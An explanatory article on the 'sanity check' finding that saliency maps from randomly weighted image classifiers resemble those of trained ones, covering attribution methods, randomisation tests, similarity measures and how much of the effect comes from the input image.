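# Why randomly initialised networks yield explanations similar to trained ones

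## What a local explanation is and how two of them are compared

A local explanation of a neural network's output scores each part of one input by how much it mattered to that output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the photograph, which might be bright on a bird and dark on the sky behind it. People use these maps to debug classifiers and to check automated readings of medical images. The maps are useful for this only if they depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on that dependence in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reporting that networks with random weights often produce maps much like those of trained networks.

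### Weights, layers and training

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sums on. Between layers there is usually a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(z, 0), leaving positive sums unchanged and setting negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear function.

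The image networks in this literature mostly begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right gives zero on a patch of even brightness, because the terms cancel, and a large value where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right. The grid of results is called a feature map, and a layer produces one feature map per filter. Pooling then shrinks each map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The layers near the output are fully connected, which means that every unit has a weight for every number in the layer below. The last of these layers gives one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits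 into probabilities.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the longer paper that replaced the first one, gives a small example. Its network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 32 filters of 5 × 5 weights, a pooling step, 64 more filters of the same size, another pooling step, 1,024 fully connected units and ten logits. After training, it classifies 99.2 per cent of the test digits correctly. Random initialisation is the state before training, when every weight is a random draw and the network's answers are guesses. In this network, the weights are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0, standard deviation 0.01 and its tails cut off.

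During training, a program feeds the network labelled examples, measures the error in its probabilities, computes how that error would change with each weight, and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and examined what its layers responded to. The second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The lower layers, near the input, settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers, near the output, needed 40 to 50 passes. The simple local patterns that activate the lower layers, such as edges and patches of contrast, are called low-level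 features.

### How the methods build a map

The input $x$ has $d$ entries, and $S_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. An explanation method returns an attribution map $E(x)$, which has one score for each entry of $x$. Many papers call this a "saliency map" or "sensitivity map". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of one class also rises when the scores of the others fall.

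Their map is the **gradient**:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as its pixel gets slightly brighter. In a linear score $w \cdot x + b$, the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. Close to any one image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient in place of $w$, so the size of each gradient entry can be read the same way. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel.

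**Gradient times input** multiplies the two entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ denotes:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Its pictures are sharper than those of plain gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, caution that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the image can create an edge in the product even where the gradient has none, and a pixel with the value zero can never show up.

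Both methods look only at the slope where the input happens to sit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the distance covered:

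$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the score. The entries always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

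The baseline represents the absence of a signal, and for images it is commonly all black. The attributions depend on which baseline is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign ½ to each input, but with (1, 0) they assign 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Both results are correct because each explains the change in $f$ from a different baseline.

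**SmoothGrad** averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a pixel's gradient can differ widely between two images that look identical to a human, and they reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at a single point. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well for them, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. In their version, positive and negative gradients can cancel, and the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network. The formula in Sarpong and Commey takes absolute values before averaging, which gives a different map that is no longer the gradient of any such network.

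The next methods change the way the signal travels. Backpropagation computes a gradient by sending a signal from the output down through the layers. Suppose a number $z$ entered a ReLU on the way up, and a signal $r$ reaches the same ReLU on the way down. The true gradient lets $r$ through if $z$ was positive. The **DeconvNet** of Zeiler and Fergus ignores $z$ and lets $r$ through if $r$ itself is positive. **Guided backpropagation**, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, requires both:

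| $z$ on the way up | $r$ on the way down | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra condition was meant to keep out signals from units that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues stated explicitly that neither DeconvNet nor their own method computes a true gradient, and "modified backpropagation" is a fair name for this family of methods. The family also includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the class score backwards layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share.

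**Grad-CAM** does not go down to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout but already respond to object parts. With $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ for its number of positions,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

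The weight $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score averaged over one feature map, and the weighted sum shows where the features that favour the class are active. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for two common networks of the time. **Guided Grad-CAM** enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, which supplies all the fine detail.

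### Why new weights should give a new map

Adebayo and colleagues use a linear model, $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, to set expectations. Suppose training has produced the weights (2, −1) and the input is (3, 4), so that $f = 6 - 4 = 2$. The gradient map is (2, −1). SmoothGrad gives the same, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Gradient times input gives (6, −4), and so do integrated gradients from a zero baseline; the entries add up to 2, as completeness requires. (The general derivation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* arrives at half these values for integrated gradients, through a stray factor inside the integral.)

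If the weights are redrawn at random as, say, (−0.5, 1.5), the gradient map becomes (−0.5, 1.5) and the product becomes (−1.5, 6). In both maps, the second input now ranks above the first and every sign has flipped. A map that stayed the same through this change would carry no information about the weights. Maps can more easily stay the same in deep networks, because the calculation also depends on the input and the arrangement of the layers, which don't change when the weights do.

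There are several ways to randomise a deep network's weights. **Full randomisation** replaces every learned weight with a random one. This is the starkest comparison, but it does not show which layers a map depends on. Two other methods help show this by randomising some layers before others or separately. In a network with three layers, numbered from the input, **cascading randomisation** starts at the output and randomises layer 3, then layers 3 and 2, then all three, so its last step is full randomisation. **Independent randomisation** randomises only one layer in each test, while the other two keep their learned weights.

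Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, one for each block of layers. They replaced the biases and normalisation settings along with the filters. Their results did not depend on whether the new weights came from a truncated normal or a uniform distribution. Randomising the last layer alone reduces a classifier's predictions to guesswork. However, if a map barely changes in the early steps of a cascade, this may be because the lower layers are still trained.

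### Measuring how alike two maps are

Looking at two maps side by side is a poor way to compare them, because their appearance depends heavily on how they are drawn. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, the picture may come out almost entirely black. A map can also show positive and negative scores in different colours, or show only their absolute values.

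The main numerical measure is the **Spearman rank correlation**. It ranks the pixels of each map from the lowest score to the highest and asks how well the two rankings agree. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The value is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues chose it in their first paper on the ground that the use of an explanation lies in its ranking of the parts of the input. A signed comparison ranks the scores as they stand, and an unsigned comparison ranks their absolute values. The two can disagree badly, even on four pixels:

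| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, trained network | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Score, random network | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Signed rank, trained | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Signed rank, random | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsigned rank, both | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The unsigned rankings are identical, so their correlation is 1. The signed ranks differ by 3, −1, −1 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The correlation is lower because two of the four signs differ, about as many as would differ if the signs were random.

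Whether to use signed gradients or their absolute values depends partly on the images. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient at a pixel is evidence for the class. In photographs the sign can depend on incidental lighting. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a ball would have a negative gradient if it were dark on a bright background, and a positive one if it were white on a dark background. They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet and suspected that this was why.

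Rank correlation treats the pixels as a list and ignores which of them are neighbours. Two further measures, which Adebayo and colleagues applied to signed ImageNet maps, take the layout into account. The **structural similarity index** (SSIM) compares two maps $a$ and $b$ inside a small window, five pixels wide in their case, and averages over all positions of the window:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

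Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a map's scores in the window, σ<sub>ab</sub> is the covariance of the two maps' scores, and the constants C keep the fraction stable when the other terms in the denominator are near zero. Identical maps score 1.

The other measure uses **histograms of oriented gradients** (HOG). These gradients are the changes in value from one pixel of the map to the next, which show the edges in the picture, and are unrelated to the network's gradients. HOG divides the map into cells, here 16 × 16 pixels, and tallies how much edge there is in each direction within each cell. The similarity of two maps is the Pearson correlation between their tallies. The usual version counts directions only from 0 to 180 degrees, so reversing every sign in a map leaves its histograms unchanged. Two maps can therefore be very similar by HOG even when their signed rank correlation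 is strongly negative.

To find out what a low score looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. On all four measures (signed and unsigned Spearman, SSIM and HOG), the average was within 0.002 of zero. The highest figure in the experiment was 0.078, for HOG between two masks of uniform noise. A correlation of 0.5 between maps from a trained and a random network is therefore well above chance. But two maps of the same photograph may share a good deal of structure whatever the weights are, and the comparison with noise doesn't account for this.

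## The 2018 result and the three premises of the conjecture

Adebayo and colleagues changed their conclusion between their two 2018 papers. In the first, a short workshop paper, they reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations, and drew little distinction between methods. In the second, longer paper, they found this for some methods and the opposite for others. The conjecture about low-level features comes from the workshop paper, so it was meant to explain a broader finding than their final one.

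### The workshop paper

Adebayo and colleagues tested three networks: Inception v3 with its published ImageNet weights, a small convolutional network for MNIST, and a small MNIST multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers. They generated explanations for 200 images from each dataset. The ImageNet photographs came from ten very different classes, including banjos and scuba diving.

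They computed maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and VarGrad, which takes the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy maps instead of their mean. They applied cascading randomisation and, separately, independent randomisation to each network. At every step, they computed the unsigned Spearman correlation between each image's new and original maps and averaged it over the 200 images. They also measured how much randomisation damaged Inception's predictions on 1,000 test images, on which its accuracy was initially 97 per cent.

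The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however much of the network was random. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation dropped when the top of the network became random, but then held steady while the cascade randomised the middle blocks. As the cascade approached the lower layers, the gradient changed more than any other method, which surprised the researchers. They saw similar results in both MNIST networks.

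The perceptron result is hard to explain by architecture, because nothing in a perceptron's fully connected structure favours local patterns such as edges. If its maps also stay similar after randomisation, convolution can't fully explain the similarity.

### The longer paper

For the longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues added two methods, Grad-CAM on its own and gradient times input, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They also reported the signed Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG alongside the unsigned correlation. This was partly a response to Sundararajan and Taly, who had pointed out that integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison keeps the signs.

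The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade went on, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps again showed no change on any network or dataset.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In their maps for a test photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised. The unsigned correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A likely reason is that a random top layer combines the features below it with random signs. A feature that used to count towards the class is then about as likely to count against it, while the size of its effect still depends on how strongly the lower layers respond to that part of the image.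 A heat map of absolute values hides these changes of sign, so it still resembles the original.

Grad-CAM's pass is less certain than it seems, because its maps stayed among the most similar by SSIM, along with those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, may partly explain this. If two maps are both zero throughout a window, SSIM is 1 for that window, whatever the maps highlight elsewhere.

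Independent randomisation gave much the same results as cascading randomisation. The guided maps hardly changed whichever layer was randomised, and the structure of the input stayed visible with integrated gradients and gradient times input. The effect also appears in other networks. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a bird remains visible in LRP maps of the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 after several blocks have been randomised.

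### The X-ray example and a bug

In the longer paper's most striking example, Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate a child's age in months from a skeletal X-ray, using data from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America. They then made two guided backpropagation maps of one X-ray, one with the trained network and one with completely random weights, and called the maps "virtually indistinguishable".

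However, part of the evidence on the guided methods was wrong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the cascade themselves and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the 2018 implementation. The bug kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. The 2018 results for the last part of the cascade, including full randomisation, are therefore unreliable for these two methods.

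The finding that guided backpropagation maps ignore the upper layers still holds, but the claim that they also ignore the lower layers does not. Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights, and found that the guided maps stayed the same. They conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully.

The footnote doesn't mention the skeletal X-ray. If the buggy code produced those two maps, they would have looked alike anyway, and the example is only a single image judged by eye. A later experiment on chest X-rays had the opposite result. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports cascades on classifiers for pneumonia and for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. To pass, a method had to score below the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from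 the test set. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM all passed at full randomisation. So a trained and a random network gave less similar maps of one X-ray than the trained network gave of two different X-rays. Chest X-rays look much alike, which probably makes this threshold easy to meet, but the result is hard to reconcile with "no change".

### The formula and its premises

To explain why the maps stayed alike, Adebayo and colleagues split the network into two parts:

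$$S(x) = f\big(g(x;\gamma);\theta\big)$$

Here $g$ is the function that the lower layers compute from the image, with weights γ, and $f$ is the function that the upper layers compute from the result, with weights θ. They then proposed that

$$E(x) \propto h\big(g(x;\gamma)\big)$$

where $h$ stands for whatever the explanation method does. The upper weights θ do not appear on the right-hand side. According to the formula, the upper layers can therefore make the whole map stronger or weaker, or reverse its signs, but they can't change its pattern.

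This does not yet explain why a completely random network gives a similar map, because the formula still contains γ, and full randomisation replaces γ too. Adebayo and colleagues needed a further claim, which was that the architecture strongly affects what the lower layers represent even when their weights are random. With γ for the learned lower weights and γ′ for random ones, the conjecture has three premises:

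- The **similarity premise** is the observation itself: $E_{\text{trained}}(x) \approx E_{\text{random}}(x)$.
- The **lower-layer premise** is the formula: $E(x) \propto h(g(x;\gamma))$, whatever θ is.
- The **architecture premise** is that random lower layers do much the same job as trained ones: $h(g(x;\gamma)) \approx h(g(x;\gamma'))$.

If the lower-layer and architecture premises are both true, the similarity premise follows, but the similarity premise does not imply the other two. For example, the maps could be alike because the photograph is visible in both, and we could then infer little about the lower layers from their similarity.

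The gradient is a good test of the formula, because the chain rule shows exactly where θ comes in:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial g}$$

The first factor depends on the image and γ, and the second also depends on θ. Suppose an image has four pixels with values (5, 1, 2, 4), and the lower layer has two units, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₃ − x₄). The first unit outputs 4, and the second outputs 0 because 2 − 4 is negative. If the upper layer multiplies these outputs by θ₁ and θ₂ and adds them, the gradient is (θ₁, −θ₁, 0, 0). Changing θ rescales this map or flips its signs but keeps its pattern.

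If the image is instead (5, 1, 4, 2), both units are active and the gradient is (θ₁, −θ₁, θ₂, −θ₂). With θ = (3, 1), the first two pixels rank highest by absolute value, and with θ = (1, 3), the last two do. The formula fails because the upper layer determines which edge matters more. A real network has many active units in its lower layers, so the formula can't be strictly true of the gradient. A weaker version follows from the chain rule. The map is a weighted sum of patterns from the lower layers, and the upper layers set the weights. How similar the maps are then depends on how much the weights matter, which only experiments can settle.

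The formula is also hard to refute, because it does not specify where the lower layers end and $h$ can be chosen to account for any difference between explanation methods. Adebayo and colleagues are somewhat ambiguous about the cause, too. They attribute the similarity to the architecture in the abstract, but describe the low-level features as "mostly dominated by the input" in their list of contributions. They based the architecture premise largely on earlier work with untrained networks, such as the finding by Saxe and colleagues that random convolutional features are surprisingly useful for classification.

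### Which test bears on which premise

In the cascade, the main experiment in both papers, γ keeps its learned values until the last steps. A map that stays the same up to that point may well depend mostly on the lower layers, but its stability is not evidence of what random lower layers would do. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) divide the network in the same way in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and argue that the part that still has its learned weights is enough to keep the maps partly alike.

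| Test | Upper weights θ | Lower weights γ | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and middle steps of a cascade | increasingly random | learned | lower-layer |
| Independent randomisation of an upper layer | random in one layer | learned | lower-layer |
| Independent randomisation of a lower layer | learned | random in one layer | architecture |
| Full randomisation | random | random | similarity |

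To test the architecture premise, an experimenter has to randomise the lower layers, ideally while the upper layers keep their learned weights. If the map then changes a lot, the architecture does not determine what the lower layers contribute. If the map stays the same, the premise gains some support, provided there is separate evidence that the map depends on the lower layers at all, since a map that copied the photograph would also stay the same.

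Full randomisation is a weaker test of the architecture premise because both sets of weights change at once. Similar maps could be due to the architecture or the image, while different maps could be due to the change in either θ or γ. A reverse cascade, from the input upwards, would better separate the effects of θ and γ. Adebayo and colleagues show one in an appendix figure but draw no conclusion from it in the text.

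The gradient results in the workshop paper fit the lower-layer premise fairly well. The correlation held steady while the middle blocks became random, and the large change came when the cascade approached the lower layers. The drop at the start is a partial exception, since it means the top of the network had some influence on the pixel ranking.

But the same results count against the architecture premise. If the architecture largely settled what the lower layers compute, replacing their weights should have made little difference, but for the gradient it made the most difference. The learned values of γ evidently mattered. This evidence is limited, because by the time a cascade reaches the lower layers, every layer above them is already random, and the change may come from the combination.

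In the 2018 figures, which the bug affected, the guided maps seemed to support all three premises because they stayed the same at every depth. With the bug fixed, they stay the same when the last layer is random but not throughout the early layers. They still support the lower-layer premise, but they are no longer evidence that random lower layers can replace trained ones.

### Rival explanations

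The simplest alternative is that the input image itself makes the maps alike. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both include a factor that depends on the image and not on the weights. In MNIST, with a zero baseline, that factor is zero for every background pixel. If the input is responsible, maps from trained and random networks should be more alike under these two methods than under the plain gradient, and they should remain alike if the gradient is replaced with random numbers. The similarity should also appear as readily in a perceptron as in a convolutional network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make the related objection that the choice of tasks confounded the 2018 results.

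Some of the similarity may instead come from how it is measured. If so, the same maps should lead to different conclusions under different measures. This happened with integrated gradients, which appear insensitive to the weights under the unsigned correlation but sensitive under the signed one. A measure can also understate similarity. Binder and colleagues show that noisy maps get low similarity scores simply because they are noisy, so a method can appear sensitive to the weights without being informative about them. This may have made the gradient, whose maps are often noisy, look better than it should.

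A third possible cause is the explanation rule. Sixt and colleagues analysed a range of modified backpropagation methods and found that all except DeepLIFT gave maps that did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. (DeepLIFT passes back differences between the network's activations on the image and on a reference input.) If the rule is responsible, guided backpropagation and most forms of LRP should give the same maps when the later layers are randomised, while the gradient for the same network and image should change. This agrees with the lower-layer premise for modified backpropagation, but it treats the dependence on lower layers as a defect of particular methods, whereas the conjecture treats it as a general property of local explanations.

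These explanations could all be true, along with a weakened form of the conjecture. For instance, some of the stability of LRP maps might come from LRP's propagation rule and some from the photograph.

### Full randomisation in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares many methods under the same conditions. It reports the similarity between maps from trained and fully randomised networks, averaged over 565 test images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. The networks included ResNet-50, whose skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, and VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

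| Method | ResNet-50, unsigned Spearman | ResNet-50, HOG | VGG-16, unsigned Spearman | VGG-16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.148 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.207 | 0.348 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.224 | 0.351 | 0.216 | 0.340 |
| LRP-ε | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.341 | 0.457 |
| LRP-γ | 0.254 | 0.130 | 0.092 | 0.370 |
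| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.072 | −0.007 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.502 | 0.151 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| LayerCAM | 0.266 | 0.145 | −0.011 | 0.052 |

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominators to keep the division stable, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM. The table has no row for guided backpropagation, so we can't use it to answer the question that the bug left open.

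None of these methods gives nearly the same maps in a random network as in a trained one. The highest rank correlation, 0.341 for LRP-ε on VGG-16, is far above the level of random noise but much too low to match the workshop paper's description of the maps as "visually and quantitatively similar". For these methods, the similarity premise holds only weakly.

The differences between methods fit the input explanation quite well. On both networks, integrated gradients are clearly more similar than the plain gradient, by either measure. DeepLIFT and LRP-ε are also much more similar than the gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT (in its usual form and with a zero reference) are equivalent to gradient times input, so both contain the input as a factor, which randomisation doesn't change.

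The gradient's correlation on VGG-16 is the figure hardest to reconcile with the architecture premise. VGG-16 is a convolutional network with pooling, and any prior its architecture imposes is present whether the weights are random or trained, but the correlation is only 0.013. The gradient is noisy from pixel to pixel, however, so a rank correlation could miss a resemblance on a coarser scale. SmoothGrad, which averages out some of the noise, gives a higher correlation, though still only 0.084.

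On ResNet-50, the gradient's correlation is 0.148. The "full" randomisation of this network left the batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the feature maps, at their trained values. Adebayo and colleagues had randomised these layers too in 2018. The extra similarity could therefore come from the skip connections or from the remaining trained values, and the table doesn't show which.

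Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 is an unusual case, with a correlation of −0.502 between the trained and random networks' maps. Pixels that score high in the trained network's map tend to score low in the random network's. The weights clearly affect the map, but the two maps are still related, so a low correlation does not always mean independence.

Two further methods in *Playing the Network Backward* show how much a map can depend on the photograph. LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into patches called superpixels, which follow its visible edges, and estimate each patch's importance from the network's output on altered versions of the image. On VGG-16, their unsigned rank correlations at full randomisation were 0.257 and 0.075, but their HOG similarities were 0.864 and 0.868. The patches' importance rankings were quite different for the random and trained networks, but their outlines were the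 same because they depend only on the photograph.

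## How much of the similarity comes from the input image and the measure

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply a gradient by the image, and randomising the network doesn't change the image. On MNIST, the shared image is enough to make the maps of any two networks look nearly identical by unsigned rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed how this happens with integrated gradients in *A Note About*, a short reply to the workshop paper. They attributed the high correlations to two choices in the analysis, ignoring the signs and counting the black pixels, but did not claim that explanation methods are trustworthy.

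### Black pixels and shared zeros

With a black baseline, black pixels score exactly zero in every network. Taking absolute values makes zero the lowest possible score, so all the black pixels tie for last in the rankings from both the trained and the random network. Because nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, the two rankings agree on most of the image whatever the weights are.

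It is possible to work out how much correlation this produces. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the remaining scores are unrelated. In each ranking, the average rank of the zeros and the average rank of the other pixels differ by half the length of the list. Measured in list lengths, this gap adds $p(1-p)/4$ to both the covariance and the variance of the ranks, while the unrelated scores add $(1-p)^3/12$ to the variance only. For a large image, dividing the covariance by the variance gives

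$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This is 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation. For pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, the correlation was above 0.8 when half of the entries were shared zeros. The correlation that Adebayo and colleagues reported for integrated gradients on MNIST was close to 1.

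The position of the zeros depends on the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that integrated gradients for the same photograph diverge when the baseline changes. With a white baseline on MNIST, the zeros would fall on the white parts of the strokes instead of the background. If those parts made up a tenth of the image, shared zeros alone would give a correlation of only 0.27 for the same two networks. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), a reviewer of the longer paper accepted that black means something in MNIST, where it is the absence of a stroke, but saw no reason to treat it differently from grey or white in photographs.

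Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on a convolutional MNIST network with 50 random images and computed the unsigned correlation over only the nonzero pixels. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0 even with the black pixels included, because a signed ranking puts their zero scores between the negative and positive ones, where they add nothing to the correlation.

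Random changes of sign are enough to bring the signed correlation to 0, even if the input image is still visible in the map. Whether the shared zeros are an artefact depends on whether the question is about the weights or about how the maps look. The zeros carry no information about the weights, but a person looking at the two maps sees a digit on an empty background in both.

### The input times a random vector

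According to Sundararajan and Taly, the correlation stops at 0.4 instead of falling to 0 because the map still multiplies the gradient by the image, even though the gradient is effectively random once the output layer is. They simulated this by multiplying MNIST images by random vectors and comparing the nonzero pixels of the products. The average correlation was 0.424 (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), about where the real maps had levelled off.

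A small example reproduces all of these results. Take an image of ten pixels, six of them black, and multiply it by two random vectors, $u$ and $v$:

| | Pixels 1–6 | Pixel 7 | Pixel 8 | Pixel 9 | Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness $x$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Random vector $u$ | any | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Random vector $v$ | any | −0.3 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x \odot u$ | 0 | 0.18 | −0.24 | 0.40 | −1.20 |
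| $x \odot v$ | 0 | −0.06 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On pixels 7 to 10, the absolute values of $u$ and $v$ have a rank correlation of exactly 0. The absolute values of the products have a correlation of 0.4 on these pixels, partly because the dim pixel 7 ranks last in both. Over all ten pixels, the unsigned correlation is 0.95 and the signed correlation is −0.02.

How alike two such maps are depends on how much the brightness varies. The size of each score is $|x_i|$ times $|u_i|$, so the logarithms add up, and the Pearson correlation between the log sizes of the two maps is

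$$\frac{\text{Var}(\log|x|)}{\text{Var}(\log|x|) + \text{Var}(\log|u|)}$$

This is 0 if all the nonzero pixels are equally bright. It is 0.52 if half of them are ten times as bright as the other half and the random factors come from a bell curve centred on zero. In MNIST, the variation in brightness comes mostly from the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a matching experiment on ImageNet photographs for the longer paper. They multiplied each image separately by two random vectors, either truncated normal or uniform, and compared the products on all their similarity measures. The input dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. Variation in brightness is a more likely cause than shared zeros, which can't explain much of this because few pixels in a photograph are exactly black. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods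 of this kind could mostly return the input when the gradients are noisy, as they tend to be.

In a real random network, the image determines which ReLUs are active, so the gradient is not pure noise. The experiment therefore shows how much similarity the input alone can produce, but not how much the network adds.

### The linear case

In a linear model, the role of the input is exact. For $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ at every point on the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input, so

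$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

The scores add up to $w \cdot x - w \cdot x'$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$, as the completeness property of Sundararajan and colleagues requires.

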